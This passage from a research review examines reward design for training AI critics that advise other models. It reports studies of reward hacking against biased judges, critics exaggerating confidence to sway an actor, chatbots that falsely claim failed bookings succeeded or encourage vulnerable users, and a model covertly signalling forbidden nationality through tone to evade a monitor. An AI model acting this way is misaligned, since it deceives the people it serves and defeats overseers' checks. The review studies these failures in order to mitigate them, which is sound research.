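With the weaker judge, most of the apparent progress late in training did not appear in the scores given by any of the three other models. On HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, the model trained with this judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

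The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer had not said, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. A critic could exploit these weaknesses by asking the actor to mention every topic a rubric might include, however briefly.

Training with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did not solve the whole problem. Strong judges still preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model without it. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, which a second judge using the same rubric would not have revealed. Similarly, GPT-4 scored Yu and colleagues' critics using the same comparison instructions as the training judge, Qwen, so it could catch Qwen's individual errors more easily than a flaw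 in the instructions.

### Repairing a judge before and during training

Some weaknesses in a rubric can be found before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes bad answers that satisfy every criterion, and another revises the rubric to catch them. For example, a rubric that asks only for the capital of France would accept an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia. On nine test sets, the repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in a single attempt. They also gave the best results in 13 of 15 later training comparisons.

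The equivalent test for a critic is to write revisions that should not win. A developer could pad the original answer, add confident phrases or reorder its paragraphs, then check whether the judge prefers the result. This directly estimates b for changes that don't improve the answer.

Other weaknesses appear only as training changes the model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35B model on creative writing, using a reward model that had learned from human preferences. The reward kept rising, but the score on an outside writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

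Their remedy, Dynalize, has another model examine 32 outputs every five training steps and write penalties for suspicious patterns that the reward model seems to score highly. A judge then applies these penalties to every output. With Dynalize, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. For critic training, the same inspection should cover both the critiques and the revisions, because a critic could make the same request in every critique and so produce a repeated pattern in the actor's text.

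Retraining the reward model was less effective. In a separate experiment on counselling, Baldo and colleagues added to its training data about 15,000 pairs of responses that illustrated the exploits they had found. When they trained a model against the new reward model, its reward again rose while its score on the outside benchmark eventually fell, and most of the exploits were new. The old and new reward models were 78.5% and 78.6% accurate on ordinary test data, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

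### Practical checks

A second judge should come from a different developer and use different instructions. It should score revisions for a fixed set of prompts throughout training without contributing to the reward. If the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's stay level or fall, the critic is probably exploiting the training judge. Agreement on an untrained critic's revisions, as in Kim and colleagues' check, is not enough. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also uses a stronger model as its "gold-standard" judge, but two models can share a preference that people do not.

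A subset of tasks with ground truth can reveal such shared preferences. The developer includes some mathematics or programming problems, hides the answers and tests from the judge, and scores the revisions as usual. The judge's average score on revisions that leave correctness unchanged estimates b, and the same data give the fix and damage rates. If b is well above 0.5, the developer should read a sample of the winning revisions to see whether they are clearer or merely longer. This check can miss faults that occur only in essays or conversations, such as a judge's preference for flattery.

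Labels from such checks may also help correct the training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes auditing some responses for correctness and using the resulting labels to adjust the training updates. In simple simulated decision problems, this method reduced reward hacking and increased the number of correct responses.

For writing, the most informative check is to ask people to compare each revision with its original, without telling them which is which. The developer should also record the lengths of both texts and include revisions made without a critique as a control. The margin of error for the share of revisions preferred is about 7 percentage points with 200 comparisons and about 15 with 40. A small sample can therefore detect a judge that is badly wrong, but not a bias as slight as the one in the earlier example, which was enough to make it better to push on every answer.

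## Checking whether the reward pays for misleading the actor

Even with a perfect answer key in place of a biased judge, a critic may gain by misleading the actor, because the key checks the revision and not the critique. The argument has four steps:

1. The critique affects the critic's reward only through what the actor does with it.
2. In some cases, a false or exaggerated critique leads to a better revision than a true one.
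3. Training finds these cases and reinforces the critiques.
4. The critic's statements then stop being reliable reports, which matters when people use them to supervise the actor.

### An actor that ignores doubt

Suppose a stubborn actor revises an answer only when the critic says that it is certainly wrong. When the actor does revise, its fix rate is 0.2 and its damage rate is 0.1. The critic gives an answer a 70% chance of being wrong. If it says so, the actor changes nothing, and the answer is right 30% of the time. If it claims to be certain, the actor revises, and the chance of a right answer becomes:

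0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

Over 1,000 such answers, the exaggeration leads to 110 more right answers, but the critic also calls 300 right answers certainly wrong. The break-even point for these rates is 0.67, so the critic gains by calling any answer certainly wrong if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong. A bonus for correct verdicts would not help at 70%, because "probably wrong" and "certainly wrong" count as the same verdict.

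Some developers check the critique itself, which weakens the first step of the argument. The TAISCORE judge used by Kim and colleagues evaluates whether the critique targets a real weakness. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique for training only if the revision is correct and a second check finds the critique relevant and useful. But a relevant and useful critique can still be exaggerated.

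### When exaggeration improves the result

People sometimes behave like the stubborn actor. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people two-choice questions, such as which period a painting came from, then showed them advice with a confidence level and let them revise. People changed their response only about half the time. The researchers modelled this behaviour and calculated which displayed confidence would make the final answers most accurate. The best policy exaggerated confidence, showing even hesitant advice with a high minimum level. In a test on two image tasks with British participants, this raised final accuracy by 5.2 points over the original advice. The researchers acknowledge that exaggeration can mislead people, and they do not propose it for practical use.

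The advice in these tests was much more accurate than the participants' own answers (90% compared with 64% for the paintings). Participants also got no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to learn to discount the advice. A frozen actor cannot learn to discount its critic's advice either, but it may be better at the task than the critic. Exaggeration could then do harm, as forceful instructions to switch answers did in Zhang's test.

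Under the final-answer reward, the critic and the actor both score highest when the final answer is right. A false critique can therefore score higher than a true one only if the actor makes mistakes in using honest information. For example, exaggerating doubts about an answer helps only if the actor would otherwise give them too little weight.

Inventing an error should help the critic less often than exaggerating a real doubt. In the egg problem, the false advice earned no more reward than a true critique, and an actor that followed it would have got the answer wrong.

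There is also some evidence that training on revisions favours accurate critiques. Yu and colleagues asked people why they preferred particular critiques, and concluded from the answers that their revision-trained critics were correct, clear and constructive. The critics trained on direct preferences between critiques occasionally made incorrect criticisms. Tang and colleagues rewarded their critic for verdicts and revisions but not for locating errors, and it could still identify the wrong step in solutions from ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark. Neither result shows whether a critic overstates its confidence.

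### Whether training finds the exaggeration

Training can reinforce a misleading critique only if the critic happens to write one. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a similar problem in models that review programs. A model can answer that a program is correct, which earns a reward b without any check, even if the program is buggy. It can also answer that the program is buggy and supply an input to expose the bug, which earns a reward r if the input works.

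If the model's inputs work with probability p, the model should stay honest when pr/b is above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with two code models, a logic task and school mathematics. No run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing almost every time. In some runs slightly below it, the model also stayed honest, because training improved its inputs before bluffing became dominant. Rewarding objections too heavily caused the opposite fault. When pr/b was 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

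These models did not train on another model's revisions, but the analysis also indicates how quickly GRPO can reinforce a habit. If a share h of the outputs shows the habit, the pressure on it is proportional to:

h(1 − h) × (difference in reward)

The pressure is weak when h is close to 0 or 1, because few groups then contain both kinds of output. For example, h(1 − h) is 0.25 if half of a critic's critiques claim certainty, but 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, if only one in a hundred does. A critic can claim certainty about any answer, so training has many chances to reinforce this habit. But an invented error that happens to help with one problem may never appear again, and a limited training run could easily miss it.

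A critic may also learn slowly if the model it has to persuade rarely changes its assessment. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an experiment in which a critic earned reward for convincing a judge model of the correct verdict on another model's solutions. The critic's reward rose slowly, and the paper suggests that the judge may have been too inconsistent or too resistant to changing its initial assessment.

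### What the critic's words come to mean

A frozen actor reacts to "certainly wrong" the same way no matter how often the critic misuses the phrase. In the stubborn-actor example, an actor that was also being trained could learn that 30% of the answers the critic called "certainly wrong" were right, and start treating the phrase as a request to check again.

The economists Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) study this kind of inflation in *Naive audience and communication bias*, where a speaker's audience may naively believe what it hears. In their equilibrium, the speaker's language is inflated and the resulting action is biased, but the audience receives more precise information than a fully strategic one would. A frozen actor resembles the naive audience. If the developer trains the actor too, the two models may learn to communicate well, and the naive audience is then the person who reads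 the critiques as ordinary English.

Models that train together can start to use words in ways that do not fit their original meanings. Earlier work had found this drift in pairs where an instructor writes goals in English and an executor carries them out. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, proved that training such pairs on several tasks eliminates the drift in a family of simple signalling games, and found that it reduces drift in a complex strategy game.

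Making text sound natural is not enough to preserve its meaning. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) found that a reward for natural-sounding language reduced drift somewhat but did not keep the messages' meanings intact. Critic training often includes a similar safeguard, as when Xi and colleagues penalised their critic for moving away from its supervised starting point. Such a penalty discourages strange text, but it does little to prevent a small change such as replacing "probably" with "certainly".

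In the stubborn-actor example, a person who rejected every answer the critic labeled certainly wrong would reject 300 right answers. The final-answer reward can also lead a critic to endorse answers that are wrong by its own estimate, so the person could not accept either verdict as stated.

### Influence on the current answer and on later behaviour

A recommender system can predict clicks more accurately by modelling its users better, or by changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, examine when a learning algorithm learns to do the second. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the algorithm learns as though the incentive did not exist.

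In one test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent could give up half a point in the current round to gain a full point in the next. A basic algorithm that learned only from the current round's reward almost never made this sacrifice. The researchers then added an outer process that repeatedly replaced the worst agents with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to make the sacrifice, although the rewards had not changed. Another algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes learned to make it even without the outer process.

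A critic could influence how the actor revises the current answer or how it behaves later. Under the correction reward, for example, a critic would get more reward over time if the actor kept making mistakes that are easy to fix. The table describes both kinds of influence in Krueger and colleagues' terms.

| Training arrangement | Misleading the actor about the current answer | Shaping the actor's later behaviour |
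|---|---|---|
| Frozen actor | Present if the actor misuses honest advice | Absent |
| Actor also in training | Present if the actor misuses honest advice | Present, usually hidden |
| Actor also in training, and the developer keeps the best-scoring pairs | Present if the actor misuses honest advice | Present, may no longer be hidden |

The incentive to mislead the actor about the current answer is not hidden, because the reward arrives after the actor has reacted. The incentive to shape the actor's later behaviour is usually hidden, because each critique's reward depends only on the revision that follows it. Selecting the best pairs of models could reveal it. Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem in their simple tests by moving agents between copies of the environment, so that no agent kept the benefit of its own influence, but this worked poorly in a simulated recommender. Critics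 could similarly be rotated among several actors.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) remove such an incentive by changing what counts towards the reward. They call a part of the world, such as a user's preferences, delicate if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. Their objective scores an action as if the delicate part had stayed in its natural state.

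In one example, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The new objective scores the agent as if the person were still standing there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

Freezing the actor similarly removes the incentive to shape its later behaviour. A developer who wants to train both models could score the critiques using an older copy of the actor that the critic has not influenced. But the current actor would still learn from the critiques and might change in unwanted ways. In a recommendation simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, the new objective slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

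The same approach cannot simply remove the incentive to mislead the actor about the current answer, because a critic can earn a revision-based reward only by influencing the actor. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) shows the difficulty in a small game. One player sees a number and sends a signal to a second player, who bets on the number. The first player earns points only through the bet. When Sahbane and colleagues removed the signal's influence on the bet during training, the first player stopped deceiving but also learned nothing useful. They obtained an honest and useful player by testing each candidate strategy for deception and rejecting those that failed. Their test checked every possible situation, which is practical only in a very small game.

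A developer could remove just part of the critic's influence, by showing the actor the diagnosis but not the critic's stated confidence. Exaggerating the confidence would then earn nothing, and a separate reward could train it to be accurate. The critic might still exaggerate in the wording of the diagnosis. (MONA, which the next section covers, goes further by rewarding an overseer's approval of each step instead of its observed consequences.)

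### Training on users' reactions

The closest experiments on rewarding a model through someone else's reaction involve chatbots and users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it mentioned the error, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the original model had safety training and the method explored only by random sampling.

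In another setting, users described urges to do harmful things, such as taking drugs, and only 2% of them rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify those users from details in their background descriptions and encourage them, while behaving appropriately with the others.

The remedies had mixed results. Williams and colleagues had another model filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard benchmarks.

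These users were simulated, and a lie could raise their ratings directly. A critic scored with an answer key gets no reward for a lie that leaves the answer wrong, so the experiment overstates the risk for such critics. The 2% result is still a useful warning, because a critic trained with several actors could learn to exaggerate only with those that resist correction, and averaging over all its critiques might hide this. Developers should test honesty separately for each actor and type of problem.

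### Training on consequences

If a listener's reaction can be manipulated, one solution is to collect the rating after the consequences are known. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot can see each product's features, but the shopper has to ask about them. A rating given straight after the conversation depends on what the shopper expects from the purchase, and the chatbot can inflate that expectation. *RLHS* instead had another model simulate the shopper's decision and its outcome before a simulated shopper gave the rating.

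When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. In one example, this chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed. The chatbot trained on ratings given after the outcome said truthfully that none of them did.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people. True utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

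| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The people were about equally satisfied at first, but those advised by the chatbot trained on outcomes did much better. The benefit extended beyond shopping. On a set of hallucination tests, the average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on outcomes.

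This is substantial evidence for revision-based rewards. A developer can use an answer key to see what happened after the actor followed the advice, much as the simulated outcome shows whether the television was suitable. RLHS suggests that rewarding the result should produce more truthful critics than rewarding critiques that a reader finds persuasive.

However, the experiment does not cover the stubborn actor. False claims in the shop led to bad purchases, so rewarding outcomes discouraged such claims. Suppose a hesitant shopper would buy a suitable television only after hearing, falsely, that it was the last one in stock. The purchase would have a high true utility, so a reward based on that utility would favour the lie. In RLHS, the person or model giving the rating had also seen the conversation and could lower the score for a false claim, which an answer key applied to a revision cannot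 do.

### Testing a critic for honesty

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to directly test whether critics trained on revisions report their own assessments honestly. The closest evidence on how the source of the reward affects honesty comes from experiments by Williams and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues, but neither group trained a critic.

Before training anything, a developer can test part of the argument using critiques of answers whose correctness is known. The developer makes two versions of each critique that give the same diagnosis, one saying "probably" and the other "certainly", and has the actor revise the answer separately with each. If the confident versions lead to more right answers even where the critic has good reason for doubt, the reward favours exaggeration. With 300 answers per version, the margin of error for the difference is about 8 percentage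 points, small enough to detect the 11-point gap in the stubborn-actor example. Comparing true and invented diagnoses in the same way would show whether false critiques ever have an advantage.

During training, the developer should also check individual claims, because a critique can contain one true criticism and several false ones. As a suitable first step, *EnGRICH* (2026) instructs a model to split a critique into separate claims, keep any qualifications and quote the text that supports each one. People or tests can then check a sample of the claims to measure how often confident ones are false.

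The developer also needs the critic's own estimate to distinguish exaggeration from honest error. The developer could ask for it separately, but training may change that answer too. The critic's private reasoning may also be misleading. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained often justified harmful advice in their reasoning as good for the user. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple calculation on a model's internal activity, to predict the right verdict in their logic task. The probe could still predict it after the model learned to bluff on the easier version of that task. The same method might show whether a critic that writes "certainly wrong" still represents the answer as doubtful.

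## Choosing what to reward or change instead

A revision-based reward doesn't measure whether the critic's verdict is correct, so the simplest fix is to reward correct verdicts as well. This requires ground-truth labels for the original answers, which the final-answer reward doesn't need. In mathematics and code, the answer key or tests already provide these labels, but essays and summaries usually have none.

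### Verdicts first, then revisions

Xi and colleagues train their critic in two stages. In the first, the critic labels each answer right or wrong and receives 1 if the answer key agrees with it. The actor makes no revisions. In the second stage the actor does revise, and the critic's reward becomes:

R₁ + βV

R₁ is 1 if the revised answer is correct, and V is 1 if the verdict is correct. Both stages also penalise the critic for drifting from an earlier version of itself. In stage two, that version is the critic from the end of stage one, so the penalty helps preserve what the critic has learned about judging.

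In the main experiments β is 0.2, which is the bonus b from the break-even calculation. With f = 0.02 and d = 0.1, the final-answer reward alone favoured endorsing any answer with more than a 17% chance of being right. The bonus raises that break-even point to 0.42. With f = 0.2 and d = 0.1, it lowers the break-even point from 0.67 to 0.57. (An appendix gives β as 0.9 and reports that the results were not sensitive to it. That value would bring both break-even points within 0.03 of one half.)

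Xi and colleagues then removed parts of the method. The table shows the actor's accuracy after revision, with the critic's judgement accuracy in brackets, for 3B models.

| Version | MATH | AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised critic | 44.2 (66.5) | 46.5 (62.0) |
| Stage one only | 45.9 (78.7) | 54.7 (68.2) |
| Stage two only | 47.6 (79.7) | 53.9 (66.5) |
| Both stages, no judgement terms in stage two | 47.3 (77.7) | 53.5 (61.6) |
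| Full method | 48.6 (82.8) | 56.7 (69.9) |

The fourth row shows that a revision-based reward can worsen the judgement of a critic that already judges well. On AQuA, stage one had raised judgement accuracy to 68.2%, and stage two without the judgement terms lowered it to 61.6%, slightly below the supervised critic. On MATH, accuracy fell by only one point. Xi and colleagues removed the verdict reward and the drift penalty together, so it is unclear which removal caused the drops.

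The accuracy differences are harder to interpret, because just switching stage two to the difference reward lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on MATH and 2.8 on AQuA. Dropping stage one lowered it by 1.0 points on MATH and 2.8 on AQuA, and dropping the judgement terms lowered it by 1.3 and 3.2. These drops are somewhat larger than the switch's on MATH but about the same on AQuA. The single-stage versions may also have had less training, since each stage lasts 500 steps. Running both stages a second time raised the MATH results to 51.0% accuracy and 86.5% judgement accuracy, so some of the full method's advantage could come from longer training.

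### Why better verdicts add little accuracy

Compared with the supervised critic, the full method raised judgement accuracy on MATH by 16.3 points but the actor's accuracy by only 4.4. A corrected verdict changes the result only if it changes what the actor does with the answer. Out of every 100 problems, the actor had about 63 wrong before the critique and about 12 more right after it, which suggests that it fixes roughly one in five wrong answers. At that rate, challenging 16 more wrong answers would add about three right ones. Endorsing 16 more right answers would add even fewer if the actor spoils right answers less often than it fixes wrong ones.

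The two-stage method therefore helps most when people read the critic's verdicts to decide which answers to trust. When a 7B critic advised a 72B actor on MATH problems, the method raised judgement accuracy from 80.2% to 89.2% compared with the supervised critic, but the actor's accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 80.3%.

Xi and colleagues also tried the method on summaries of news articles, which have no answer key. A reward model scored each summary from 1 to 10, and in stage one, the critic received a higher reward the closer its own score was to the reward model's. The critic's average error fell from 2.77 points to 0.98, and the revised summaries scored higher. But the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the test results, so better judgement here means closer agreement with that model, including any bias it has toward long or confident text.

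### Correct verdicts with invented faults

A verdict reward also doesn't depend on the critic's reasons. In the egg problem, a critic that said 41 was wrong because the actor forgot to add back the broken eggs would get full credit.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found this weakness in the reward they used to train the proof verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. The verifier reads a mathematical proof, lists its problems and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and an expert's, so it could get full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly even if it invented the problems it listed.

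The remedy is a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the problems listed by the verifier exist and justify its score. The meta-verifier was trained on experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses. The verifier's reward is the old reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score supported by an analysis rated 0.5 earns only 0.5. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the same meta-verifier supplied both the ratings and the reward, so part of the rise may come from analyses that it rates more highly but that are no better.

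This remedy needs labels for the critiques themselves, which revision-based rewards were meant to avoid. Shao and colleagues argue that checking a claimed fault is easier than finding one, and used this to reduce the labelling. They generated many analyses of each new proof, had the model vote on whether the claimed problems were real, and labelled the proof according to the result. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human annotation entirely. They had trained their checker for the task, which may matter, because the off-the-shelf models Wang and colleagues tested could not reliably judge whether a critique was correct.

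*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) depends less on the checker's opinion. Experts mark the first fatal error in each proof, and the checker compares the verifier's claims with their annotations. The checker is instructed not to regrade the proof or count problems claimed after that error as false, so a verifier might be able to invent problems there without losing reward.

### Rewarding both at once

Tang and colleagues combine the two kinds of reward differently. Their critic, RefCritic, receives 1 for a correct verdict. It can earn more only if the answer was wrong and it said so. The actor then writes eight revisions, and the critic also receives λ times the share that are right.

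If the critic gives an answer probability q of being right, endorsing earns q on average and pushing earns (1 − q)(1 + λf). Pushing is better when:

q < (1 + λf)/(2 + λf)

With λ = 1, the break-even point is 0.50 if the actor almost never repairs a wrong answer and 0.67 if it always does, so the reward never favors approving an answer that the critic considers probably wrong. The damage rate doesn't appear in the formula because challenging a right answer earns 0 whether or not the actor then spoils it. The reward gives the critic a good reason to leave right answers alone, but no reason to word a mistaken challenge so that it does less harm.

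Tang and colleagues trained with λ = 0 for 600 steps and then with λ = 1 for another 300. The first phase takes less compute because it needs no revisions, whereas the second can require 8,192 revisions per step. The table shows a 14B actor's accuracy after revision on two years of the AIME and on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems.

| Critic's training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
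|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Supervised only | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Verdicts only | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Verdicts only, trained for longer | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Both rewards from the start | 19.5 | 21.4 | 54.3 |
| Verdicts first, then both | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The fairest comparison is between the fourth row and the last, because it accounts for the extra training. The revision reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points. Rewarding verdicts alone had already produced about four fifths of the total improvement. As in the web-page experiments by Meng and colleagues, teaching judgement first worked best.

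The revision reward helped less with critics built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to reason at length. Verdict training raised that model's accuracy as the actor on AIME 2025 from 49.1% to 55.1%, and a second phase that added the revision reward raised it to 56.3%. The second phase lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on AIME 2024 and 0.1 points on OlympiadBench, despite its 300 additional training steps.

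Rewarding verdicts improved revisions more for Tang and colleagues than it did for Xi and colleagues on MATH, possibly because Tang and colleagues' critics learned to work through the problems in detail. During reinforcement learning, the Qwen critic's average output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500. A critic that has solved a problem can give better advice, but it can also state the solution. Tang and colleagues used simple rules to filter out supervised examples that risked leaking answers. The reward doesn't penalize giving away the solution, so a developer who adopts it would still need gates like those that Macina and colleagues used for tutors.

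Neither reward removes luck from the revisions, though averaging over eight revisions reduces its effect. Polezhaev and colleagues also tried having the agent continue once with the critique and once without it, using matched random choices, and rewarding the critic with the difference between the two results. If the agent would have succeeded by luck anyway, both runs tend to succeed and the critique gets no reward. Unlike an average baseline, the subtracted result varies with the luck of each run, so it can reduce noise even among critiques of the same answer. The critic trained this way improved earlier than the one trained on plain outcomes, but the test covered only 20 tasks. Polezhaev and colleagues kept the plain reward because it was simpler.

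### Scoring the answer separately from the feedback

*ProCrit* separates the critic's assessment of a draft from its advice. The critic scores the draft 0, 1 or 2 and also writes feedback on it. The actor always rewrites its analysis, even when the score is high.

In *ProCrit*, the critic's feedback earns +1 if the revision fixes a wrong answer, −1 if it spoils a right one and 0 otherwise. The paper treats feedback with no observable improvement as neutral so that the critic won't learn to write generic or unnecessary comments. But a post is either sarcastic or not, so these values equal the difference reward, and under GRPO they favour the same critiques as the final-answer reward. When a draft is right, a generic comment that leaves the answer unchanged earns the highest possible reward. The reward discourages generic comments only on wrong drafts that a better critique could have fixed.

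The score has its own reward. If s is the score, the critic receives s − 1 when the draft is right and 1 − s when it is wrong. On average this gives:

(s − 1)(2q − 1)

For a draft with a 60% chance of being right (q = 0.6), a score of 2 earns 0.2 on average and a score of 1 earns nothing. The middle score is never the best choice unless q is exactly one half, so this reward trains the critic to sound certain. A reward based on squared error, such as 1 − (s/2 − R₀)², would avoid that, where s is the critic's score and R₀ is 1 for a right draft and 0 for a wrong one. It would make the middle score best whenever q is between 0.25 and 0.75, and it would need no additional labels.

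*ProCrit* reports F1 scores for detecting sarcasm on two versions of the same dataset. With the full reward, the revised answers scored 83.1 and 80.7. Without the feedback reward they scored 82.6 and 79.4, and without the score reward 82.2 and 79.6. Removing the reward for correct formatting had a similar effect (82.4 and 80.1), so these differences are weak evidence of which term matters most.

In the controls, the actor's drafts scored 81.1 and 78.4, and revising them without a critic lowered the scores to 75.9 and 77.1. A supervised critic raised the scores to 81.5 and 79.4, and reinforcement learning raised them further, to 83.1 and 80.7.

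However, revisions guided by the trained critic lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 85.7% on posts from a different website. The published rates imply that the revisions correctly identified about 9 additional sarcastic posts but mislabelled about 24 additional sincere ones as sarcastic. Penalising harmful revisions during training did not prevent them on unfamiliar material.

### Training the actor to handle criticism

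A developer can also leave the critic unchanged and train the actor, so that needless challenges do less harm. Xu and colleagues did this with ReCrit. The model answers a science question, receives feedback and answers again. The feedback may be hostile, neutral or supportive, but it contains no information about the right answer, so the model has to decide from its own reasoning whether to change its first answer.

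The second answer receives the transition rewards listed earlier, from 1.0 for a correction to −1.0 for a harmful reversal. With training, the 4B model's average accuracy after criticism rose from 38.15% to 51.49% across three science benchmarks. Corrections increased from 0.3% to 19.1% of all questions, but harmful reversals also increased, from 1.4% to 5.5%. The trained model therefore changed about 15% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with about 4% before training.

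An experiment with the 9B model suggests where the extra reversals came from. Each row of the table adds one component to the row above, except that the transition reward replaces the final-answer reward.

| Training | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.78 | 2.68 | 45.40 |
| Final-answer reward | 3.89 | 3.72 | 45.03 |
| Reward for transitions | 7.54 | 3.33 | 50.12 |
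| Adjusted weights | 7.27 | 2.17 | 51.24 |
| More weight on the second answer | 8.11 | 1.68 | 53.00 |
| Finalization module | 13.54 | 4.58 | 55.59 |

Through the fifth row, training did what Xu and colleagues intended. Corrections nearly tripled, and harmful reversals fell by more than a third. The last component, a separate model of the same size, reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses the final option. It added 2.6 points of accuracy but nearly tripled harmful reversals. A developer who wants an actor that keeps its correct answers might do better without this component.

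The values for the four transitions matter more here than in critic training. Xu and colleagues compare several attempts at a question, each with its own first answer, so a second answer can score well under the final-answer reward just because the first happened to be right. Rewarding the transition corrects for some of that luck, which doesn't arise when every critique in a group concerns the same answer.

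Comparing revisions of different first answers has a drawback too. Suppose three attempts in a group of four turn a wrong answer into a right one, and the fourth keeps a right answer. Each correction earns 1.0 and the kept answer earns 0.6, so the average is 0.9. Training then makes the fourth response less likely because it scored below average, although keeping the right answer was the model's best option. Comparing several revisions of the same first answer would avoid this.

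Ordinary supervised training did not teach the model when to change its answer. For the 4B model, it raised corrections from 0.3% to 1.2% of questions, but it also raised harmful reversals from 1.4% to 2.2%. Xu and colleagues tried several supervised versions and found that corrections and reversals generally rose together. In the version that changed answers most, reversals outnumbered corrections. Examples of good final answers seem to have made the model more likely to change an answer without teaching it which answers to change.

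The penalty for staying wrong also needs careful tuning. Increasing it from 0 to 0.1 raised corrections from 3.48% to 5.09%, but at 0.4, corrections fell sharply and harmful reversals rose.

ReCrit needs an answer key to grade both answers, and Xu and colleagues say that open-ended work would require stronger judges. ReCrit also doesn't correct the critic's errors. An actor that has practised only on uninformative feedback may not use specific objections well, so a developer should measure its fix rate with real critiques before pairing it with a critic. If a revision-based reward then trains that critic, the actor's lower damage rate will encourage the critic to push for more needless changes. The same would happen if the developer simply let the actor skip doubtful issues.

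Training the actor can reduce the need for a separate critic. On MATH, Xi and colleagues' 7B actor answered 45.7% of problems correctly without a critic and 58.4% with their two-stage critic. SCoRe, which trains a model to correct itself, reached 56.5% in their comparison. The separate critic judged answers more accurately (85.2% compared with 72.5%), and developers can use it with other actors.

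### Approving a critique before the actor uses it

A critic rewarded for revisions can still gain by misleading the actor, even with a bonus for correct verdicts. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a more radical change for agents that act in several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces a step partly for its later results. Under MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), the agent learns from any immediate reward and an overseer's advance estimate of how useful the step will be, rather than from later results. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

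One of their experiments closely resembles critic training. A model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the rewrite. In the artificial data, nationality predicts the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to covertly convey the applicant's nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and with more doubt for an English one, and the decisions matched the tone. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions.

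The hidden signals returned when Farquhar and colleagues changed how they calculated the approval, rewarding each rewritten application by the quality of the decision a frozen model made after reading it. A revision-based reward has the same structure, because it scores a critique by what a frozen actor achieves after reading it. The comparison exaggerates the danger for mathematics and code, though, because a critic that scores well against a reliable answer key has at least helped to produce a right answer, while the loan model scored higher by using forbidden information.

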